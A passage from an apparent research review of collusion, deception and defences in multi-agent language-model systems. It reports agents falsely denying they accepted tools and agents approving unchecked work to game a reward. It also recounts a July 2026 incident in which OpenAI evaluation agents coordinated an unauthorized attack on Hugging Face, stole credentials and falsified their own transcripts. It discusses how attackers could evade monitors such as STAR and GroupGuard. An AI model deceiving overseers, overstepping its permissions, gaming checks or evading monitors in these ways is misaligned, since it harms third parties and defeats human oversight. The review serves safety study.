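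Tests on the four newer models provide better evidence that some agents treat acceptance as something to hide. When the researchers asked agents that had accepted a tool whether they had done so, the agents falsely denied it in 72 of 456 cases. Almost all the denials came when the agents had been told that the observer could see their public statement but not the record. The two GPT models denied accepting unfair tools but never fair ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair tools, so a denial does not always mean that an agent considers the tool wrong.

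### Approving work that nobody has checked

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave two agents a rule they could satisfy only by rejecting each other's work. The agents had no secret tool or hidden channel. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the game and analyses the runs that Shi and colleagues published.

The two agents play ten episodes and remember what happened in earlier ones. Each episode has five steps:

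1. Each agent does its own task, such as looking for a bug in a program, and the system records its work in a log.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages about their work, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log.
4. Both learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and receive 10 points for each verdict that did.
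5. Each writes a private note on why the episode earned that reward.

The logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages can carry only about 1,000. The complete log never arrives, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

In 93.6% of runs across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the log in at least one episode. This usually happened in more than one episode. On ten sets of tasks that Luo, Fu and colleagues examined, the share of episodes in which both agents did this ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The share was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was best at the tasks themselves.

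The scoring explains why. Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. An agent that has not seen the log can expect

accept: 10 × p points
reject: 10 × (1 − p) points.

Accepting unseen work earns more points on average than following the rule whenever p, the chance that the work is correct, is above one half. In tests with Qwen3.6-27B, agents completed about 87% of their tasks correctly, so the expected score was 8.7 points for accepting unseen work and 1.3 for following the rule. The gap widens as agents become more competent, because the rule then makes them reject good work more often.

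An extra penalty for approving faulty work would have to be very large to remove the incentive to accept work unseen. Suppose a correct verdict scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, approving faulty work loses a further λ, and the work is correct with probability p. Luo, Fu and colleagues show that accepting the work unseen still scores better on average than rejecting it unseen unless λ is at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p). This threshold is about 11 when p is 87% and 36 when p is 95%.

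Agents learn about the incentive from the feedback. In the tests with Qwen3.6-27B, agents that rejected without the log were told 91% of the time that their verdict was wrong. Agents then began to reinterpret the rule in their private notes, and one wrote that it should not automatically reject when the log was missing. In the published runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 64% of the time after such a note and 11% of the time after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%.

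### Collusion, or adaptation to a bad reward?

Two agents that approve each other's work without looking at it are not necessarily colluding. Collusion requires coordination, and here each agent already has a reason to accept whatever its partner does, because the scoring gives both agents points for both verdicts.

| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Alice rejects | 10.0 | 2.6 |

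Alice gains 7.4 points by accepting, whether Bob accepts or rejects. Alice and Bob could both learn to accept without ever discussing it. In a cartel, by contrast, each member depends on the others to keep the agreement, because a firm that raises its price alone usually loses customers.

The best test of whether the agents' decisions depend on each other comes from pairing an ordinary agent with one that Luo, Fu and colleagues had trained to follow the rule. Ordinary Qwen3.6 agents accepted without the log in 72.5% of verdicts when paired with another ordinary agent and in 69% when paired with the trained agent, which rarely accepted without it. That difference could easily be chance, so the ordinary agents were not reciprocating their partner's leniency.

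*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) provides further evidence from three models that played the game with two rounds of messages per episode instead of five. Pairs that never received a reward never both accepted in 450 episodes, so the reward was necessary to start the behaviour. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been accepting without the log read it and approved only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. In a smaller test on one model, an auditor asked agents whether the log had arrived and warned that their partner would lose 10 points if they told the truth. None of the 60 answers was a lie, whereas agents loyal to a conspiracy would probably have lied to protect their partners.

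Other results are harder to explain as innocent adaptation. The agents had instructions to maximize their reward *while complying with* the verdict rule, so the rule was supposed to take priority over points. In 9 of the 45 pairs that Cahyono studied, the agents explicitly agreed in their messages to accept without complete logs, which is clearly coordination. All nine pairs ran on Gemini or DeepSeek models.

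An impossible rule cannot fully explain this behavior either. In another version of the game, the messages had enough room for the complete log, so agents could have sent or asked for the rest of it. Ordinary Qwen3.6 agents still accepted without the complete log in 35% of verdicts, even when Luo, Fu and colleagues ignored small formatting differences.

The behaviour also continued after Cahyono told established pairs that the reward had stopped and that the rule was unchanged. Both agents still accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Cahyono therefore treats the start of the behaviour as a reasonable adaptation and its persistence as the problem. However, the behaviour can persist without an agreement between the agents. When Cahyono replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer that always rejected, the remaining agent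 still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It seems to have believed that the protocol was to accept summaries. If so, it had learned the wrong rule from misleading feedback and was not planning to evade the real one. An agent's written reason may not reveal why it acted, but this one fits the agents' honesty with the auditor.

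Most of these cases are therefore better described as two agents separately learning to break the same rule. The minority that made an explicit agreement did collude. Both failures leave work unchecked when an operator relies on the agents to check each other. But a search for secret messages would not find the more common failure, which is caused by the scoring. Luo, Fu and colleagues also found that training can almost remove the behaviour even when the scoring stays the same.

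### What counts as unprompted?

*Colosseum* counts collusion as unprompted only if the agents' instructions give no weight to any goal except the group's. By this strict standard, the evidence for collusion that benefits the colluders is weak. The clearest cases of agents gaining from unfair coordination come from studies that gave the agents their own goals, such as points or profit.

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* shows why people disagree about such cases. Agents acting as sellers in a simulated auction could use an optional chat channel, and their instructions did not mention collusion. Models from every major developer formed cartels, and one agent proposed that the sellers all ask for 63 in the next cycle and not undercut each other. But the instructions told each agent to maximize its total profit and described it as purely an execution algorithm. A critic could say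 that these instructions amount to asking for a cartel, because fixing prices is an effective way to maximize profit and nothing else in the agent's role gives it a reason not to.

That objection is wrong if it means that the agents did not collude. Companies also try to maximize profit, and price fixing is still collusion when nobody orders it. An instruction to earn money is realistic for a trading agent, and its developer would want to know that it can lead to a cartel. The objection does limit the result, which shows how agents behave under a strong incentive, not whether they tend to collude without one.

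Removing the incentive to collude helps test whether agents do so unprompted. *Voluntary Collusion* deleted the instruction to maximize survival and points but kept the scoring. All eight open-weights models behaved as before. GPT-4.1's acceptance of secret hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the private channel 100% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for hints and 68% for the channel. The instruction therefore explains much of the behaviour in some models and none in others. In the peer-checking game, by contrast, no pair began to collude without a reward.

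In all of these experiments, researchers created the temptation to collude. A less artificial case occurred in July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation coordinated an intrusion. Luo, Fu and colleagues note that no human had directed it.

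## What did the July 2026 OpenAI incident show about coordination between agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, or flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant each one to work alone. But about 1,200 found one another through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and copied private data.

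No human had told them to do this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI, the developer, published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, along with a longer technical report.

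### A goal built on a shared mistake

Many of the agents had tasks they could not pass legitimately. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of cases the specified flaw cannot be exploited. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

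The main board began on July 8, when an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. However, some had read the published description of ExploitGym, in which a solution counts only if the agent got the flag in the intended way. They concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating.

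OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The mistaken belief that the check existed spread through the board and through notes that agents left for their successors. The agent that started the board passed its findings, including the warning about the scorer, to a newcomer that became one of the main coordinators. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it normally could not report back on whether it had passed. Unlike in Ahn and Chang's memory experiment, where an attacker had to plant the false note, these agents misled one another by passing on claims they believed.

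Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
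| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver of the incident. But it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face because of the imagined check, days after they had found the flag. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The classification can't show which emphasis is right, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check it in detail and found the two motives hard to tell apart.

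### How one agent's reasons became another's

Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, but a message from another agent could override their doubts. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, noted that this was unauthorized, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although its peer had no more right to approve the action than it did. Another agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

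Agents also persuaded one another to risk failing their own tasks when the group's experiments required it. One agent had promised to take down the program it was supposed to attack, so that the group could see whether a substitute would load, but then tried to delay. A peer argued that the reluctant agent had already seen the flag improperly and had no score left to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. The agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group and apparently agreed. The argument depended on the mistake about the scorer, which had not disqualified anyone for seeing the flag.

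The same influence could also restrain agents. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The objecting agent appears to have been the one that found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others to use. It followed a rule against deceiving people but ignored the more important rule against breaking into the company's systems.

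In these examples, agents read a message and then acted on it, but the examples cannot show what the agents would have done without the message.

### Objections and refusals

Both accounts describe agents that refused to take part, but OpenAI gives them more prominence. It quotes agents that called the attack unethical and withdrew, and it reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. It does not say how many. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns very rarely changed what agents did. They found one agent that decided to avoid the attack entirely and another that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials.

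More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack took part in it, some perhaps only briefly. At most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

No agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and a search of the whole set found only three to six that considered it. Some of them decided that reporting the problem was not their task, and others saw no way to report it but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the group as the authority.

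### How the agents divided the work

The newcomer that inherited the first agent's notes sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of these assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. But most agents chose on their own to join a project that was already under way. When one agent posted a promising way into Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds switched to the attack.

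The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could own a shared resource, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13.

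The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that its peers were blocking its work and ignoring its requests to pause.

Most agents shared discoveries freely, even when this did not help with their own tasks. OpenAI describes agents offering expertise in exchange for help, but Wijk and colleagues found that explicit trades made up very little of the activity. They also saw no sign of agents working only on their own tasks and leaving the common work to others.

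Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a single long-running agent could not have, partly because some agents sacrificed their own runs to inform the rest, but they could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13, the group had still not found a general way past the check it imagined, and OpenAI reports that none of this work improved the agents' scores.

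### How reliable is the evidence?

The investigators had an unusually full record, consisting of the messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning they wrote before acting. To test how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the transcripts capture slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

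The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Until the third visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The larger set they then received changed their understanding considerably. It showed, for example, that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of their own transcripts. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

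The investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read in that time, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

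OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It covered events only up to July 13, before agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems, and excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, so the report paraphrases many other passages, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators state that, apart from redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

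The two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own account. Both also have gaps. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues report that agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

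### What one incident can establish

The incident shows that agents can coordinate a serious attack without an explicit attack objective. The evidence of coordination is stronger than in most laboratory studies of unprompted collusion, because the agents assigned work, asked for permission and made promises to one another. The incident fits Rose and colleagues' test for collusion better than Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, which requires every colluder to gain. The agents gained nothing, and some knowingly gave up their own chances for the group.

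The case also differs from the debate experiments, where a few malicious agents try to mislead an honest majority. Here almost the whole group came to share an improper goal, and the main victim was outside the group.

No researcher had trained these agents for this attack, but their training had encouraged related behavior. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI says in its technical report it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly shared information through channels they were not supposed to use, and training reinforced the habit. The agents involved in the attack also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.

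OpenAI calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The evidence supports "unexpected" better than "rare". Agents had already built a message board during training in May, and after OpenAI unknowingly erased it in early July, they built another within days. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. But none of this shows how often attacks like the one on Hugging Face happen. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, but a model can do that alone. The 700 attackers also can't be counted as 700 independent cases, since most were copies of one model reading the same messages.

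We also can't tell from the incident which cause was decisive. The concentration on unsolved tasks suggests that impossible tasks mattered, and agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure, but the test didn't measure whether agents would coordinate. The message board clearly increased the scale of the attack, but it may not have been necessary for misconduct. In May, an agent had already tried to get a missing file from Hugging Face with somebody else's exposed credentials.

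Separating these causes would require experiments that change one condition at a time, such as giving agents impossible tasks with and without a way to communicate. Outside researchers cannot currently run these experiments on the main model because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access.

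## Which defences work, and against which attackers?

Some defences for groups of agents correct the messages that agents read or remove suspicious agents. Others change the rule for combining agents' answers or train the honest agents to respond differently. Each relies on the attacker having some weakness, such as making false statements or giving answers unlike those of honest agents, so a success rate means little without a description of the attacker.

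### Correcting the messages

STAR, which Luo, Zheng and colleagues developed alongside their cooperative attack, checks agents' messages sentence by sentence. After every round, a model called the verifier reads the question and each agent's message. It labels each sentence true or false, gives a confidence from 0 to 1, and writes a correction for each sentence it labels false. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidence values for the sentences labelled false. If the score exceeds 0.3, STAR corrects the message before the other agents read it and excludes the agent from the final vote.

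In one example, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer is "concert", but an attacker argues for "building". The verifier accepts the attacker's first two sentences, about lighting and sound systems, and rejects the third, which concludes that the building needs the power. The verifier's confidence is only 0.4, but that crosses the threshold. The correction is that the band needs electricity for its instruments and amplifiers at the concert.

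The table shows how well groups of three honest agents and two cooperating attackers did with all or part of STAR. It also includes G-Safeguard, an earlier defence that uses a trained neural network to find suspicious agents from the pattern of messages and isolates them.

| Group accuracy under cooperative attack (%) | Average of three models and three question sets | GPT-5-Nano, MMLU | GPT-5-Nano, LogiQA |
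|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.3 | 39.25 | 6.5 |
| STAR, exclusion from the vote only | 42.5 | 52.75 | 20.25 |
| STAR, corrections only | 62.7 | 73.75 | 33.25 |
| Full STAR | 69.6 | 80 | 41 |
| G-Safeguard | 59.3 | 70.25 | 52 |

STAR did best overall, but G-Safeguard beat it by 11 points on LogiQA with GPT-5-Nano. Logic questions should be hard for STAR, because an argument can be invalid even when every sentence in it is true. However, the gap may not be reliable, because in groups of seven with three attackers, STAR scored 51% on the same questions and G-Safeguard scored 50.25%.

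Most of the gain came from the verifier's corrections, so much of it may come from the verifier's own knowledge. A correction can give away the answer, as in the stadium example, and a verifier that knows the answers would help a group even without an attacker. Luo, Zheng and colleagues never test the verifier alone, for instance by asking it the questions directly. They also don't name the verifier model or report how accurate the groups were without an attack.

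STAR's results with GPT-3.5-Turbo suggest that the verifier added knowledge. Groups of these agents using STAR answered 77% of MMLU questions correctly while under attack. In the 2024 experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues, honest GPT-3.5 agents got only 61.6% right before any debate. The two studies used different samples of questions, but a defence that only cancelled out the attackers would be unlikely to raise accuracy so far above what the agents normally achieve individually.

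If the verifier can answer the questions by itself, the operator may not need the group. STAR could help much less if the verifier has no more information than the agents do. STAR would also have little to correct in an attack that uses only true statements.

### Removing suspects

GroupGuard, by Tao and colleagues, looks for collusion in how agents treat one another, without judging whether their statements are true. An auditor agent labels each message as support, criticism or neutral information and builds a graph from these labels. It then looks for clusters of agents that endorse each other. For a cluster of n agents,

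loyalty = total strength of support within the cluster / n(n − 1).

GroupGuard detects a false consensus by combining loyalty with how strongly the cluster criticizes agents that disagree. It detects group exclusion by combining loyalty with the share of outsiders the cluster has criticized. It detects targeted suppression by looking for an agent that receives unusually heavy criticism from a few sources while its share of support falls sharply.

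Suppose C and D endorse each other with strength 1 and criticize all three other agents. Their loyalty is 2/(2 × 1) = 1 and they criticize every outsider, so they get the highest possible score for group exclusion. But two honest agents would get the same score if they alone had found the right answer and kept defending it, so the graph can't distinguish them from colluders.

GroupGuard therefore tests suspects before removing them, using multiple-choice questions whose options range from cooperative to malicious. It chooses the questions by running simulations with known attackers and finding which questions best separate them from honest agents. If a suspect's answers identify it as an attacker, the software permanently blocks its outgoing messages. With DeepSeek-V3.1 under a false-consensus attack, detection accuracy was 63.4% with the graph alone and 83.2% with the test questions. After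 GroupGuard removed the attackers, these groups averaged 94.2% on their tasks, close to their original level.

GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88%, depending on the model and the type of collusion. Across the nine combinations of model and attack, it beat G-Safeguard by an average of about one percentage point, which could be chance. Its clearer advantage is that it needs no training, whereas G-Safeguard has to learn from labelled examples.

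The attackers in these tests were told to mislead the group but, as far as the paper describes, were not warned about test questions. A more careful attacker could choose the cooperative option whenever a question looked like a test.

*SentinelNet* (2025) gives each agent its own detector, so the group doesn't depend on a single auditor. Each agent uses its detector, which is trained on simulated attacks, to rank its neighbours by credibility, and ignores the lowest-ranked ones. The paper reports that this identified nearly all malicious agents within two rounds of debate. Such a detector may do worse against attacks unlike the simulated ones.

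In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues used supervisors outside the system to identify and disable malicious models. On average, this restored performance to 95.31% of its initial level. Without a defence, scores had fallen by only 7% to 8% on average, so if the averages cover the same tests, the supervisors made up less than half of the loss.

### Choosing the answer that most others resemble

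An operator may not be able to find every attacker, so Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, instead try to stop attackers from determining the group's answer. In their systems, a manager agent splits a task into subtasks and gives each to a group of agents, ten by default. The agents answer without reading one another's work, so attackers can't persuade the others. A rule called SecMAS then selects one of the answers.

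SecMAS converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of answers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. In a group of m agents with at most f attackers, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers most like it. SecMAS selects the answer with the highest score.

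Suppose there are ten agents and the defence allows for two attackers, so each answer's score depends on the six answers most similar to it. The eight honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. The two colluders submit identical wrong answers, which have a similarity of 0.4 to the honest ones.

| | Most similar answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | six honest | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 |
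| Colluder's answer | one colluding, five honest | 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.0 |

The colluders lose because each has only one ally to raise its score.

Wang and colleagues prove that SecMAS selects an answer close in meaning to the correct one, provided the honest answers are close to it. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct answer, the selected answer has a similarity of more than

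1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

The honest agents may sometimes fail, so the full theorem also gives a probability that the condition holds. The formula requires m > 2f + 1, which allows up to four colluders in a group of ten. The experiments tested SecMAS against two colluders by default, and it still did very well against three.

The guarantee is weak unless the honest answers are almost perfect. With two colluders among ten agents, C² is about 10.2. If the honest answers have a similarity above 0.98 to the correct answer, the selected answer's similarity is guaranteed to exceed about 0.8. If they reach only 0.9, the guaranteed minimum falls below zero, which excludes very little. With four colluders, the minimum is only 0.5 even when the honest answers reach 0.98. Without an attack, the systems' final answers averaged about 0.80 to 0.84 similarity to the correct solutions.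 If the subtask answers were no closer than that, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, and the case for SecMAS rests on its experimental results.

Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS against an attack that drafts malicious answers, tries them on a copy of the system and revises them over 15 rounds. In the strongest version, the attacker knew the aggregation rule, the manager's model and all the honest answers. It made the final answer wrong on at most 2% of tasks against SecMAS, compared with 90% to 94% against Jo and Park's method, which combines several evaluators' scores, and up to 100% against other rules. But SecMAS became vulnerable when the operator allowed for one attacker and there were two, so Wang and colleagues suggest allowing for half the group minus one.

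These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose attackers got past a meaning-based filter by voting with the honest majority and altering only the reasoning. Wang and colleagues' attackers were much easier to distinguish because they promoted wrong solutions that the researchers had chosen to be very different from the correct ones. The similarity between these solutions and the systems' normal answers was only about 0.3.

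When the attacker could promote any wrong answer, the search favoured answers further from the truth. This is a poor way to beat SecMAS, because a small but important error would be harder to detect. "The chest holds 560 gems" and "The chest holds 595 gems" have nearly the same wording, and their numerical representations could be very close. SecMAS works well against attackers that need a clearly different answer, but the experiments do not show that it would stop an attacker promoting a subtly wrong one.

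### Training agents to resist persuasion

The trained attacker in *Persuasion from Within* wrote fluent arguments for wrong answers. The researchers first tested three filters adapted from methods for reaching consensus on numbers or answers, but these did little to stop the attacker. The researchers then trained the honest agents to resist.

| Honest agents' accuracy in debate (%) | No attack | Under attack |
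|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.9 | 25.4 |
| Ignore the dissenting answer with least support | 68.4 | 46.1 |
| Ignore agents less confident than oneself | 67.9 | 32.3 |
| Ignore one reply that scores below one's own | 68.3 | 36.8 |
| Train the honest agents | 71.3 | 68.8 |

To create the training examples, the researchers ran the attacker against the honest agents and saved what each agent had read before it replied. They had the honest agents' model write several new replies to this material, then compared each reply with the answer the same agent had given at the same point in a debate on the same question without an attacker. They labelled a reply "consistent" if the answers matched and "swayed" if they did not. Training on 5,652 pairs taught the model to prefer consistent replies.

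This method trains agents to give the answer they would have given without the attacker, even if that answer is wrong, and never tells them the right answer. It also raised accuracy under P-RL, the strongest earlier persuader, from 42.8% to 68.1%, although the agents had not trained against that attacker.

The agents may have learned to recognize bad arguments, or only to resist changing their answers. Their accuracy without an attack did not fall, but that is weak evidence that they can recognize bad arguments. Debate among copies of one model adds little to accuracy, so an agent that ignored its peers completely might also do well.

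A better test would add a more capable honest agent and see whether the trained agents still learn from it. In experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, adding an honest agent running on a different model raised a Llama group's accuracy by 29 points. Training that removed this benefit would harm any group whose members know different things.

### Rewarding evidence instead of correct guesses

PROVE addresses misconduct that can arise without an attacker. Luo, Fu and colleagues developed it for the peer-checking game in which two agents learn to approve each other's work without receiving the complete log the rule requires.

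An extra penalty λ for approving faulty work would have to be very large, because agents that approve everything rarely pay it. When partners' work is correct 87% of the time, an agent without the log can expect these scores (with +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one):

| Extra penalty λ | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| 5 | 0.09 | −0.74 |
| 11 | −0.69 | −0.74 |
| 12 | −0.82 | −0.74 |

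The penalty has to exceed about 11, and this minimum rises as agents get better at their tasks, so a penalty that works early in training may later be too small. A very large penalty also makes training less stable, because a few rare failures dominate the score. The underlying problem is that agents still lose points for following the rule whenever their partner's work is good.

PROVE removes that problem by making the reward depend on whether the log arrived.

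| Reward during training | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is the better choice however reliable the partner is. But an agent that rejects everything earns less than one that obtains the log and judges correctly. The software splits the log into 50-character pieces and counts it as obtained if at least 99% of them appear in the partner's messages.

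PROVE also rewards each step according to what it affects. The reward for a message is the average of the rewards for both agents' verdicts, because the message can help either agent obtain evidence. The reward for a private note depends on the agent's next verdict, since agents often talk themselves into relaxing the rule in these notes. A separate reward for the agent's work on its own task depends on whether the answer is correct. Without this task reward, training made the agents worse at their tasks.

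Luo, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on fewer than 200 games of six episodes each, then tested it on new games of ten episodes. Both agents approved work without the log in 65% of episodes before training and 1% afterwards, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. The agents still received the misleading feedback, but they were less likely to conclude from it that they should relax the rule. When a note did relax the rule, the next verdict followed the note 9% of the time, down from 72% before training.

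The improvement held when the researchers reworded the rule, when they halved or doubled the message limit, and when the partner was an untrained agent that accepted work without the log. When the messages had room for the complete log, the share of verdicts that accepted work on the basis of a full log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the agents had not just learned to reject work.

PROVE depends on evidence that software can check automatically. A debate about history or medicine has no complete log, and the required evidence may itself be misleading. When the log cannot arrive, agents that follow the rule have to reject all the correct work along with the incorrect work. The operator then needs to provide a way to send the log as well as train the agents.

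### What protection costs

A defence that removes agents will sometimes remove honest ones. In a group of three honest agents and two attackers, removing one honest agent by mistake turns a 3–2 majority for the right answer into a tie. Readers can often learn little about this risk from the published detection rates.

STAR's "detection accuracy" is the share of attackers caught, which was always above 70%. It does not count honest agents that the verifier flagged. STAR could flag up to three of the five agents in a round, and flagging three at random would catch 60% of the attackers on average. GroupGuard's accuracy figures do not separate missed attackers from honest agents wrongly identified as attackers.

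*Persuasion from Within* reports that its monitor accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker, which is more often than it identified the trained attacker (13%). Removing agents on this monitor's advice could do more harm than good.

False alarms matter more when attackers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious agents and wrongly accuses 10% of honest ones. About 84% of the accused are guilty if two agents in five are malicious, as in many of these experiments, but only about 7% are guilty if one agent in a hundred is malicious.

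Some defences make it harder for honest agents to work together. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (AAAI 2025) tested this in groups where one compromised agent sends malicious instructions that others may follow and pass on. One defence "vaccinated" agents by giving them false memories of having received such instructions and handled them safely. This reduced the spread but tended to make the agents less able to collaborate. General safety instructions had a similar drawback.

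A defence also did harm in the consensus game in *Persuasion from Within*. When there was no attacker, letting honest agents ignore one low-scoring reply cut agreement from 45.8% of games to 25.1%. The filter didn't protect against the trained attacker, which reduced agreement to about 14% with or without it.

The defences vary widely in how much computation they need. STAR roughly doubled the tokens used per question, from 17,707 to 36,029. ARGUS, which uses additional reasoning to find and correct misinformation, used more than seven times as many tokens as an unprotected group. GroupGuard's detection used about 2,800 tokens per question, partly because it asks test questions only when the graph looks suspicious. SecMAS adds little computation of its own, but it needs several agents to do every subtask. Adversarial training and PROVE need a lot of computation up front but add no extra checking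 when the agents are in use.

### Attackers that know the defence

Of the defences described here in detail, only SecMAS was tested by its developers against an attacker that adapted to it. The attacker knew how SecMAS chose an answer and used a copy of it to revise its own messages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger adaptive attack might still succeed, especially when honest answers vary in quality.

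The "adaptive" attackers in the STAR experiments adapted to each other's messages but not to the verifier. An attacker that knew about STAR could look for false claims that the verifier accepts, or build its case from true sentences. Tao and colleagues note that colluders could avoid detection by GroupGuard by imitating normal interaction, and leave this to future work. Two attackers with the same target could also vote together without endorsing each other, though they would lose the benefit of mutual support.

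PROVE was tested under changed conditions and with an untrained partner, but not against an attacker trained to defeat it. A malicious partner could send a complete, genuine log of work that contains a subtle error. The log would provide the evidence that the rule requires, but the agent would still have to find the error.

*Persuasion from Within* did not retrain its attacker against any defence. The final attacker had learned to persuade agents that lacked the defensive training, and it could be trained in the same way against a model of the more resistant agents.

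## Which assumptions do the findings depend on?

The ten studies in the table cover the main ways researchers have produced bad behaviour in groups of agents. Their designs differ in almost every respect, so one study's success rate is weak evidence about another's.

| Study | Source of the bad behaviour | Attacker's knowledge | Attackers and agents | Task | Aggregation rule | Models | Measure of success |
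|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
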